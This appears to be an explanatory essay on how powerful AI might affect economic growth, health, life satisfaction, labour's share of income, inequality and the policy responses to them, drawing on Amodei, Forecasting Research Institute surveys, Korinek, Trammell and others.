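The employees may also know something outsiders don't. In IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, so its experience may show what will happen elsewhere. That seems plausible for other software companies, but less convincing for hospitals or building firms, where much of the work is physical and employees don't have large budgets for AI.

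### Anchoring on the past and outdated scenarios

Economists may have a different bias called anchoring, which means staying too close to a number they have just seen. Karger and colleagues displayed past growth prominently beside their survey questions, and they acknowledge that this may have held the forecasts down.

A comparison with Anthropic's survey suggests that growth forecasts depend heavily on how people are asked. Anthropic's researchers inferred forecasts from answers to other questions, and IT之家 reports medians for 2030 of 17.1 per cent for employees and 5.4 per cent for the public. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly, the median was 2.4 per cent. The surveys took place months apart, and 2.4 per cent is an average for 2025–29, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap. Few people have a settled opinion about GDP growth, so those asked directly may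 mostly repeat the number on the screen, while an inferred figure also depends on the researchers' own assumptions about the economy.

Part of the rapid-progress scenario has also already happened. It included AI that shortens years of research to months or days, and in mathematics OpenAI's model needed an average of about three hours of computing for each of its October solutions, many of them to problems that had been open for decades. AI at the end of 2026 still falls well short of the rest of the scenario, which included robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists who gave the scenario a 14 per cent chance a year ago might well give it more today.

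Greater confidence in rapid AI progress would not by itself bring economists' growth forecasts close to those of AI developers. A separate panel of experts in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than the main survey's respondents did, but made similar economic forecasts. Going by the median answers, even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would expect growth of only 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s. To reach the 10 to 15 per cent that Amodei suggests, economists would have to change their minds about how such AI affects an economy.

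## Judging what abundance would do for health, poverty and life satisfaction

A country's growth rate is a poor guide to how many of its people die young or enjoy their lives. Amodei tries to predict these outcomes directly for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei says the medical predictions will almost certainly be wrong in the details, and is more confident in some than in others.

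### Amodei's predictions and the steps after a discovery

| Prediction | Amodei's confidence | What has to follow the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | High, given the record of the twentieth century | Clinics, supply chains and willing patients in the poorest countries |
| Cancer cases and deaths down by 95 per cent or more | Thinks it possible, but expects some rare cancers to persist | Early detection, and treatments cheap enough for everyone |
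| Prevention of Alzheimer's disease | A good chance eventually, with less hope of reversing existing damage | Treating people years before they have symptoms |
| Cures for most mental illness | A guess, and very uncertain for psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities | Diagnosis, and patients who keep to the treatment |
| A human lifespan of about 150 years | In line with the last century's trend, though it may sound radical | Healthy people taking treatments for decades |
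| About half of the health benefits reaching even the poorest countries | A reasonable timeline, given a huge effort | Money, honest administration and public trust |

Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades, and Amodei infers from this trend that a century of progress would eliminate most cancer. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64 per cent in fifty years and 87 per cent in a century, and a 95 per cent fall would take nearly 150 years. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which laboratory research cannot speed up.

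The lifespan prediction is harder to support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, as Amodei acknowledges. Saving a baby can add 70 years to a life, while curing an 80-year-old's cancer adds far fewer because another disease of old age usually follows. Reaching 150 would therefore require slowing ageing itself. As evidence that this is possible, Amodei cites some drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and some turtles that live for 200 years.

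A cure can be hard to make and pay for. CAR-T therapy, one of the great discoveries on Amodei's list, reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, and has largely cured some kinds of leukaemia. But a laboratory has to prepare each treatment from the patient's cells, and the price is several hundred thousand dollars, so most of the world's patients cannot get it. Amodei expects markets to lower such prices in rich countries, and voters there to demand access. Some people will refuse new treatments, as some refuse vaccines, but Amodei thinks most eventually accept technologies they can choose for themselves.

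For mental illness, the delay depends on the kind of treatment. An AI coach that helps people change their habits could reach anyone with a phone almost immediately. Screening embryos for inherited risk, which Amodei also proposes, would take decades to show results. Schizophrenia usually appears in early adulthood, so screening that began in 2035 would prevent few cases before the 2050s.

### Health and growth in poor countries

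Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can invent treatments, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix with intelligence than scientific problems are. The outlook for health is more hopeful because centrally run campaigns have worked before, as with smallpox, and some inventions would make delivery easier. Malaria patients now need treatment each time they catch the disease. A single-dose vaccine would require only one visit, and releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry the disease would require none.

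Amodei describes an economic "dream scenario" in which developing countries grow by 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. Amodei says that at 20 per cent, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years.

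The upper end of that range is roughly right. Ten years of 20 per cent growth multiplies output 6.2-fold. If the population stayed the same, that would raise income per person from about $2,000 to $12,400, close to China's level. With the population growing by about 2.5 per cent a year, income per person would rise 4.8-fold in ten years and only 2.2-fold in five. Amodei also says that incomes in much of the rest of the developing world would rise above today's US level of about $75,000 a person. To reach that in ten years, a country would need to start at $12,000 or more, and India and Indonesia are far below that.

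### What an expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth survey of a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the panel forecast what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 were slow or rapid. For health, the table gives the experts' median forecasts. For life satisfaction, it gives the range that covers most groups' medians.

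| | Latest figure | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| US life expectancy | 79 years (2023) | 85 years in 2100 | 95 years in 2100 |
| World life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 5.44 (2025) | About 5.5 to 5.6 in 2040 | About 5.5 to 5.6 in 2040 |

If the difference in deaths grew steadily from nothing in 2030 to 1.15 million a year in 2050, rapid progress would prevent about 11 million deaths over those twenty years. Superforecasters and the public also expected rapid progress to prevent deaths, but fewer.

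Yet many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would be the main reason for the fall in the near term. They blamed the deaths on poverty and inadequate health systems. This is plausible, because doctors can already cure most tuberculosis and malaria and control HIV, yet 2.5 million people still died of these diseases in 2023. Several forecasters thought AI could help more by making the worst-affected regions less poor.

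The experts expect American life expectancy to rise by 16 years over the next 77 years with rapid AI progress, to 95 in 2100, and by 6 years with slow progress. Americans gained about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, so the gain expected with rapid progress is only about a fifth faster. But further gains have to come mostly from keeping old people alive, so 16 more years would take much more medical progress than the last 13 did. Even so, 95 is far below Amodei's figure of 150, which might be reached within a decade or so of powerful AI.

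Optimists on the panel thought AI would tackle the main causes of death in ways that all Americans could afford. Others expected the rich to gain most. Some pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so the United States could raise its life expectancy a lot just by catching up.

The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent a year in 2050 with rapid AI progress, compared with about 2 per cent over the past two decades. The experts expected developing economies to grow by close to 6 per cent in 2050, compared with 4.4 per cent in 2025 and nearly 6 per cent a year in the 2000s. They gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10 per cent in advanced economies and 11 per cent in developing ones.

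Poor countries would then grow faster but catch up with advanced economies more slowly. At 6 per cent growth a year, their output would double every 12 years, instead of every 16 at 4.4 per cent. But if advanced economies grew by 5 per cent a year, the ratio between the two groups' output would take about 73 years to halve, compared with about 30 if poor countries grew by 4.4 per cent and advanced economies by 2 per cent.

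Some respondents feared that AI would close the usual route out of poverty, in which workers leave farms for more productive factory jobs, and that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. Amodei shares the concern about countries that have not yet industrialised.

### Whether more income brings more satisfaction

The life satisfaction figure comes from a Gallup poll that asks people where they stand on an imaginary ladder, from the worst possible life for them at 0 to the best at 10. Forecasters often noted that the world average had barely moved through the 2008 financial crisis, Covid and the recent inflation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who expected the average to stay flat or fall also wrote that AI's wealth would not be widely shared and that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose". No group's median forecast exceeded 6.1 in any scenario.

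The steady average may hide improvements. Because it counts every person equally, it can stay flat while satisfaction rises in every country, if the least satisfied countries grow fastest in population. People may also change what they mean by the best possible life. Someone who learns that others live to 120 in perfect health might put an excellent life of 85 years lower on the ladder.

Economists have argued about income and happiness for half a century. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that average happiness had not risen between 1946 and 1970, although incomes had. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and that each doubling of income goes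 with a similar rise in satisfaction, even among countries that are already rich.

Countries with twice the income of others tend to score roughly half a point higher on the Gallup ladder. If the same held over time, doubling everybody's income would raise the world average to nearly 6. The panel's forecast of 5.5 to 5.6 therefore implies that world income will grow little by 2040, that little of the growth will reach the poor, or that growth raises life satisfaction less than comparisons between countries suggest.

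Richer countries also tend to have better health and government, so income may not be what makes their people more satisfied. Lotteries provide a cleaner test because chance decides who gets the money. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that Swedes who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

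But a lottery winner gets richer while the neighbours do not. Erzo Luttmer, in *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), found that Americans report being less happy when people living near them earn more. If everybody's income rose together, people might gain less satisfaction than a lottery winner does. The two sides disagree mainly about how much less. Comparison probably matters less to people who lack food or medicine, so growth in poor countries should raise satisfaction more reliably than further growth in rich ones.

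### What stays scarce when most goods are cheap

People's wish to own what others lack also limits what abundance can supply. In *What will be scarce?*, Kristof Madarasz and Imas describe experiments in which people would pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group could not have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. Factories cannot satisfy this wish, because making enough for everyone removes the exclusivity people were paying extra for.

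Human involvement is another source of value that machines may not be able to copy. In an experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy instead of one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21 per cent more. Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

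About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. Imas is hopeful that a similar shift could follow if AI makes most goods cheap, with people spending more on relational goods such as teaching, nursing, therapy and live performance. The richest fifth of American households already spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in total, and the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas warns that the argument is weaker for poor countries whose economies depend on making standard goods for rich ones.

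Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) lists many other things that will stay scarce. Nobody can make more natural beaches or historical artefacts, and only so many private jets can have a clear flight path at once. Other goods are useful mainly for beating a rival, so their output could rise enormously and leave people no better off. If both sides in a lawsuit hire lawyers who are ten times better, for example, neither is more likely to win.

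Trammell doubts that human services will keep a large share of spending, because enjoying them takes time. Machine-made entertainment might become so good that people would not spend an evening at an ordinary concert even if it were free. A commenter on Imas's essay, apparently Trammell, adds that since the Dark Ages, rich people have spent more on human performers than poor people have. Yet today's far richer population spends almost nothing on them, the commenter argues, because people kept inventing other things to buy.

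Neither argument can be tested well yet. In an interview by Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas said that economists lack data on how demand for different goods responds to prices. Both economists are also mainly concerned with where people will spend their money rather than how satisfied they will be. Human attention might even become more plentiful, since people who no longer need to work would have more time for their friends and children, but high status cannot, because one person can rise in rank only if somebody else falls.

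### Purpose when machines do everything better

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if AI went well and no practical task needed human effort. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes the problem of shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to work, from that of deep redundancy, in which other kinds of effort lose their point too. For example, nobody would need to exercise if tiny machines conditioned the body during sleep, or to study if AI could add knowledge directly to the brain.

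Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. People would need a culture of leisure and an education that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation. Some evidence supports this. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, in *Changing Identity* (2014), found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although their daily lives changed little. Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from failing to do what society expects, and that harm should shrink if society stops expecting people to work. But this finding may not apply to a generation that never worked, because retired people have usually had a career to look back on.

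Bostrom suggests that under deep redundancy, AI could give people what he calls artificial purpose by setting them difficult challenges. Pleasure, beauty and enhanced minds might also make up for some loss of meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, which people could no longer do if all their effort was redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough for a meaningful life.

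Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning, and that he does not systematically defend his own theory against its rivals. A reader can therefore accept everything Bostrom says about life in utopia and still not know whether it would be better than life now.

Amodei is less troubled by the loss of purpose than by the question of how people would earn a living. Most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. Amodei enjoys swimming and video games despite knowing that others are far better at them, and thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, describes an emerging consensus that relationships are what will remain once machines do everything else. But many relationships grow out of shared work, so people might have to find new reasons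 to meet.

### Measuring gains through the value of life

Ladder scores do not measure how long people live. If Americans' average satisfaction stayed the same and life expectancy rose from 79 to 95, each person would get about 20 per cent more life at the same level of satisfaction. The scores also leave out people killed by malaria, because polls survey only the living.

Philip Trammell and Charles Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose a measure that counts both how long people live and how good their lives are. They start from the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. In an example from Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, if workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, they are valuing a life at $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million.

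New kinds of goods are the main reason not to rely on GDP. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that about $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today. More money would not have helped him, because nobody had invented the drug. GDP can even grow more slowly after a good invention. For example, an economy might make only food, with output growing 5 per cent a year, when somebody invents the string quartet, a service whose productivity grows only 1 per cent a year. As people get enough food, they spend more of their income on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 per cent, although everyone is better off than if they could buy only food.

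The amount people will pay to avoid death depends on how much they value the rest of their lives and on how much an extra dollar is worth to them. Rich people may pay more simply because they will miss the money less. Trammell and Jones correct for this with the formula

growth in the value of remaining life = growth in the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

Impatience is the rate at which people discount their future wellbeing. Trammell and Jones set it at 1 per cent a year. If people are that impatient and can earn 4.7 per cent on their savings, they will save until a dollar next year is worth about 3.7 per cent less to them than a dollar now. The last two terms therefore estimate how fast an extra dollar loses its value.

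Trammell and Jones estimate that the value of a statistical life in the United States grew by 6.0 per cent a year between 1940 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation. The formula gives 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3 per cent a year, so the value of an American's remaining life rose about sevenfold over the 84 years. Conventional calculations based on consumption give roughly a doubling.

The result, however, is sensitive to the choice of period and interest rate. For 1980 to 2024 alone, the formula gives 3.4 + 1 − 4.9 = −0.5 per cent a year, a total fall of about a fifth. That is hard to believe of a period in which Americans gained the internet and about five years of life expectancy. Trammell and Jones use an interest rate one percentage point above that on short-term government debt. If the right margin is four points, the value of remaining life has fallen by more than half since 1940. They also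 point out that people may pay more to avoid death because fewer of them believe in heaven, rather than because life has improved.

The same problem would affect any attempt to measure the benefits of AI this way. Suppose the value of a statistical life doubled in ten years, growing 6.9 per cent a year. With interest at 5 per cent, the formula gives a gain of 2.9 per cent a year, or about a third over the decade. But very fast economic growth would probably raise interest rates, and at 9 per cent the formula gives a loss of about a tenth over the decade.

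A more direct way to measure what a technology is worth to people is to ask how much money they would accept to give it up. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to go without AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress was rapid. A minority of heavy users would account for much of that average. In experiments in 2019, people wanted about $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, though differences in method make this hard to compare with the AI figures. People evidently value some technologies at far more than they pay for them, even though their answers to the ladder question hardly change.

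Longer life may hold its value better than any other benefit as people get richer. Coey (2026) draws on a 2007 paper by Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who argued that a third car or another television adds less and less to a year of life, while an extra year of life does not lose its value in the same way. Coey speculates that people in a very rich economy would spend a large share of their income on living longer. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that even at today's incomes, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an American, more than the country's yearly output per person.

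## Working out who receives the gains

Faster science will benefit people only if they can afford what it produces. The labour share is the part of a country's income that workers receive as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. People with few investments live on their pay, so a boom that does not raise wages may do little for them.

### How automation moves income from wages to capital

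Suppose an insurance company pays people $100 to check a claim, and an AI system learns to do it for $90. The workers lose $100, the owners of the AI and its computers receive $90, and the saving is only $10. If the AI costs $20 instead, the workers still lose $100, but the saving is $80. The company's customers can spend that money on other things, including things people still make, so wages rise elsewhere. Automation is therefore worst for workers when it is only slightly cheaper than they are. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

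The division also depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. When many companies want more machines at once, the price of using machines rises, and their owners take part of the saving. Korinek and colleagues, whose three scenarios for 2030 cover only the automation of cognitive work, use this approximate rule:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the price of using capital = rise in productivity

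The weights are the starting shares of income, 60 per cent for workers and 40 per cent for owners. In the middle scenario, AI raises productivity by about 3 per cent and the price of using capital by about 4.5 per cent. The higher price of capital accounts for 0.4 × 4.5, or 1.8, of the 3 points, which leaves 1.2 points for workers. Dividing by 0.6 gives a wage rise of about 2 per cent. If the price of using capital had not changed, wages would have risen by about 5 per cent.

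In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent by 2030. If GDP without AI is 100, the sums are as follows:

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132.4 | +32% |
| Pay to workers | 60 | 0.452 × 132.4 = 59.8 | Almost none |
| Income to owners of capital | 40 | 0.548 × 132.4 = 72.6 | +81% |

Owners of capital receive all of the extra output. Workers who keep their jobs earn 9.7 per cent more on average than they would without AI. But unemployment is 11.9 per cent instead of 3.8 per cent, and the loss of jobs cancels out the rise in pay.

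Income also moves from some workers to others. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, are 11.5 per cent below their path without AI. There are also 21.5 per cent fewer jobs in those occupations, so their total pay is 31 per cent lower. Wages in all other occupations are 34 per cent higher, because AI makes the economy richer without doing the work of electricians or carers. That gain depends on Korinek and colleagues leaving out rapid advances in robotics. If robots could also do manual work, electricians could face lower wages and fewer jobs too.

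Whether cognitive workers lose mainly pay or jobs depends on how easily employers can cut wages. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive workers' pay would be 42 per cent lower than it would be without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of them would be unemployed. If wages hardly adjusted, their pay would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24 per cent would be unemployed.

The economy's gain would be almost three times cognitive workers' loss, so the country could afford to compensate them. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore these workers' lost income. They also point out that no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to new technology, and that American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

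### Whether wages catch up in the long run

Standard economic theory predicts a better outcome for workers in the long run. High returns encourage people to build more machines, and competition among these machines brings the return back down to its usual level. Capital then earns no more per dollar than before, so the productivity gains have to go to wages.

Korinek and colleagues test how much this matters by varying how readily the supply of capital responds to its price. The last two columns of this table show each group's share of income multiplied by GDP in the extreme scenario.

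| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its price | GDP | Average wage | Workers' total pay | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | −9% | −17% | +78% |
| 3% (main version) | +32% | +10% | About 0 | +81% |
| 6% | +37% | +18% | +7% | +82% |
| No limit | +43% | +30% | +17% | +82% |

Owners gain about 80 per cent in every row, but workers as a group may gain or lose. Even in the bottom row, which represents the theory's long run, the labour share falls to 49 per cent, so wages can rise a great deal while workers' share of income shrinks.

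The hopeful theory can fail in several ways. The adjustment may take decades, too long to help somebody who loses a job in 2029. Shortages of land, electricity or chips could keep capital expensive. The savings from automation could be small. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI spreads widely and replaces workers but saves only a moderate amount on each task, and capital expands slowly. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, but workers' total pay falls, and protecting the income of cognitive workers would use up 84 per cent of the economy's gain.

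The theory fails most completely if machines can make everything, including more machines, without human help. Extra machines would then stay useful no matter how many there were, and the return on capital would not have to fall back to normal.

The history of automation is somewhat reassuring. In Patel's interview with Imas and Trammell, Imas recalls that the economist David Ricardo predicted around 1820 that machines would take over the work of his time. They did, yet the proportion of Americans of prime working age with jobs is now close to its highest ever. Labour's share of income has also stayed near 60 per cent through two centuries of automation.

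Sources disagree about whether the labour share has begun to fall. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that the American labour share reached a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, probably on a narrower measure than the 60 per cent that Korinek and colleagues start from. Imas cites research that finds no fall when the accounting rules are held constant. If the share had already been falling for decades before AI, its decline would in any case be weak evidence of AI's effect.

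Patel doubts that work people want done by a human, such as serving coffee or dancing in a ballet, can keep the labour share up. People who earn money this way will spend some of it on machine-made goods, but a fully automated factory has no workers to spend that money on human services. Money would leave the human economy unless the owners of the machines kept spending it there.

### Lasting inequality under full automation

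Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask what would happen if machines could replace people in all production. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Tools were useless without workers, so as the rich accumulated more tools, the return on each tool fell and wages rose. A review of 2,419 published estimates supports this view for the United States.

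Robots that need no human workers would remove this correction. The share of income going to capital would approach 100 per cent, and everybody's income would depend on what they owned. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for company shares. The poorest half of Americans own about 1 per cent of shares, and much of their wealth is in their homes, which contribute nothing to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country of 0.63, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

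Inequality would keep rising if the rich earned more on their investments than everyone else. After fifty years, a fortune earning 8 per cent a year would be about four times the size of one that started equal but earned 5 per cent. Rich investors can already buy into private companies that are closed to most people, and whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Under full automation, the descendants of a family that wasted its inheritance would have no way to rebuild it, because they could no longer earn money by working.

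Trammell and Patel make no claim about when this will happen, and they accept that wages could be very high in absolute terms. Someone with a tiny share of an enormous economy might live better than a millionaire does now. Their prediction is therefore compatible with abundance, but most people would depend on decisions made by a few.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share could rise but doubts that it would approach 100 per cent. It could stop at 70 or 80 per cent if the return on new machines fell too low to justify building more. Fast progress also makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a return of at least 3 per cent, machines have to return 33 per cent a year, however many already exist.

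In the early years, that is less of an obstacle than it looks. Binder's estimate that a fully automated industry could double its output about once a year implies returns well above 33 per cent. Land and raw materials would eventually become scarce, so Albrecht is probably right about the very long run. But even a labour share of 20 per cent would make most people's pay a small part of the economy.

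A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay thinks today's rich families would lose out too. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital that outsiders find hard to value, and AI systems would understand them best, so the human share of wealth could fall towards zero. For this to happen, AI systems would have to own property or control it against the owners' wishes. Ordinary competition might not lead to this, because an owner can let an AI manage money without giving the money away.

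### Countries with little capital

Since about 1950 the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who produced little for lack of equipment and know-how. A foreign company could bring in both and pay low wages. Suppose making a shirt takes $6 of labour in a rich country and $1 in a poor one, and shipping costs $1. The poor country has a $4 advantage. If robots can do the same work for 50 cents anywhere, that advantage disappears, and the poor country's shirt costs $1 more because of shipping.

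Factories in poor countries have also taught workers and managers skills that later helped them move into better-paid industries. Under full automation, Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to catch up with rich ones more slowly or stop catching up. Each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it had at the start.

Some countries can sell natural resources rather than labour. American companies, for example, are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But payments for natural resources make up only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own much of poor countries' natural resources, including about half of South Africa's.

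A country outside the AI supply chain could still benefit from cheap medical advice, better crops and free teaching. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected rapid AI progress to speed up growth in poor countries, but to speed it up more in rich ones. The danger is greater for countries that need to import AI services and equipment but can no longer export goods made with cheap labour. Taxes in rich countries would not automatically help them, since a basic income funded by American taxes, for example, would go to Americans.

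Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would share AI's benefits among its members and help bring those benefits to developing countries. Members could, for instance, coordinate their approval of new drugs, which could speed up access to medicine but would not replace the income that factories used to bring in. The coalition would also give less to countries outside it, since Amodei wants countries to gain from joining and lose out if they are excluded.

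### Governments that no longer need workers

Most governments depend on taxing their people's wages, so they have a reason to pay for schools, roads and hospitals that make workers more productive. Companies have a reason to offer good pay and conditions because they need to attract staff. According to an argument that became known in 2025 as the "intelligence curse", these reasons would disappear if AI did the work. Governments could fund themselves by taxing a few AI companies, much as some oil states fund themselves with oil, and would gain nothing financially by educating or supporting anyone.

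Oil states show that this can happen but does not have to. In *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences largely to whether rulers feared a revolt. AI-run surveillance and weapons could weaken this incentive by making revolts easier to prevent. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, shares the proceeds through a public fund.

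"Gradual disempowerment", another argument from 2025, extends the same reasoning from work to culture and politics. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes it, AI outperforms people in one area after another until institutions slowly stop serving human interests, without any sudden takeover. Each change makes the others easier. For example, people who earn less have less political influence, and a government that listens to them less may do less to protect their income. The 2026 critique objects that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption.

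Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everybody would. Somebody has to own the capital, and governments could tax any money AI systems earned. The dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have a strong interest in staying in control and could get good advice from AI. Davidson therefore thinks power is much more likely to end up with a few people than with none, if developers can make AI do what people want. A gradual change would also leave more time to respond than a sudden one.

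For everyone else, the difference between these outcomes may not be large. Property and taxes protect people only as long as the state enforces the rules. That is true today too, but people who lose their savings can still earn a living. If they could not earn wages, a single change in the law could take away everything they have.

The strongest evidence against the intelligence curse is that rich democracies already spend heavily on people who do not work. Epoch AI raises this objection to its own warning that democracy could fade once workers can no longer strike. Pensioners cannot strike either, yet governments support them. But pensioners can vote, most have worked, and nearly all taxpayers expect to become pensioners themselves. We don't know whether support would be as generous if most voters had nothing to offer the people paying for it.

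### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main proposals deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would fix | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance and incentives to keep staff | Sudden loss of pay for people who change jobs | Does nothing for people who cannot find work |
| Cash transfers, including basic income | Poverty among people without wages | A later government could cut them |
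| Taxes on capital | Growing concentration of wealth | Owners could invest abroad or save less |
| Taxes on land and natural resources | Raises money without driving capital away | Too small a source of income |
| Public wealth funds | Gives everyone a share of profits | The state could misuse or spend the fund |
| Individual capital accounts | Gives people property of their own | Owners could sell up, or hold the wrong assets |

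Trammell and Patel favour a steep, worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the richest and especially for large inheritances. People seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving less than other taxes on capital would. Worldwide agreement is important because investors can easily move their money. If two countries start with equal capital that earns 5 per cent, and investors put all their new money into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. At a return of 100 per cent, this will take less than a year.

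Even a worldwide tax on investment returns could lower wages. Suppose savers insist on 5 per cent after tax. If the government takes a fifth of their return, machines have to earn 6.25 per cent before tax, so companies build fewer of them. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. Albrecht concludes that workers would end up paying the tax, and in this simple model they would lose more in wages than the tax raised.

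But that conclusion holds only if savers supply as much capital as anyone wants at 5 per cent. In that case, wages also do well out of AI, as the bottom row of the earlier table shows. When capital is slow to expand, wages do badly, but owners also find it harder to avoid the tax. A capital tax therefore works best when workers most need it. The objection also matters less as the labour share falls, because wages make up less of total income.

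A flat tax on consumption, paid back in equal amounts to everyone, would not discourage saving. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this advantage but point out that the tax would slow the concentration of ownership without preventing it. Land cannot move abroad to escape a tax, but a tax on natural resources could raise at most what they earn, which is roughly 5 per cent of total income.

Cash transfers are simple but expensive. City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse* calculates that paying every British adult about £400 a month would cost over £200 billion a year, comparable to the budget of the National Health Service. Fast growth would make such payments easier to afford. Giving $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. That is roughly a tenth of today's GDP, but about 7 per cent of the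 $44 trillion economy in the extreme scenario.

Brookings, a think tank, describes American proposals that include public wealth funds, wider share ownership and direct taxes on companies' use of AI. A public wealth fund gives people a claim on profits that grows with the economy. But if the state buys shares after investors have already come to expect an AI boom, the previous owners will have made most of the gains.

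Amodei wants to begin with better statistics and with measures that slow job losses, such as training grants, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance. Under wage insurance, someone who moved from an $80,000 job to a $50,000 one would receive up to the $30,000 difference each year. If lasting unemployment became widespread, Amodei would add long-term income support, such as a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Universal capital accounts are another option.

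Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), released with the essay, sets out the details in three stages, which Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises. Capital accounts and wage insurance come first. More generous unemployment insurance follows if unemployment reaches recession levels, and payments similar to a basic income come only if it reaches unprecedented levels. Anthropic's summary page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also proposes letting existing capital accounts, which can now hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. That would give ordinary people a share in the gains, but it would also bring AI companies more investors.

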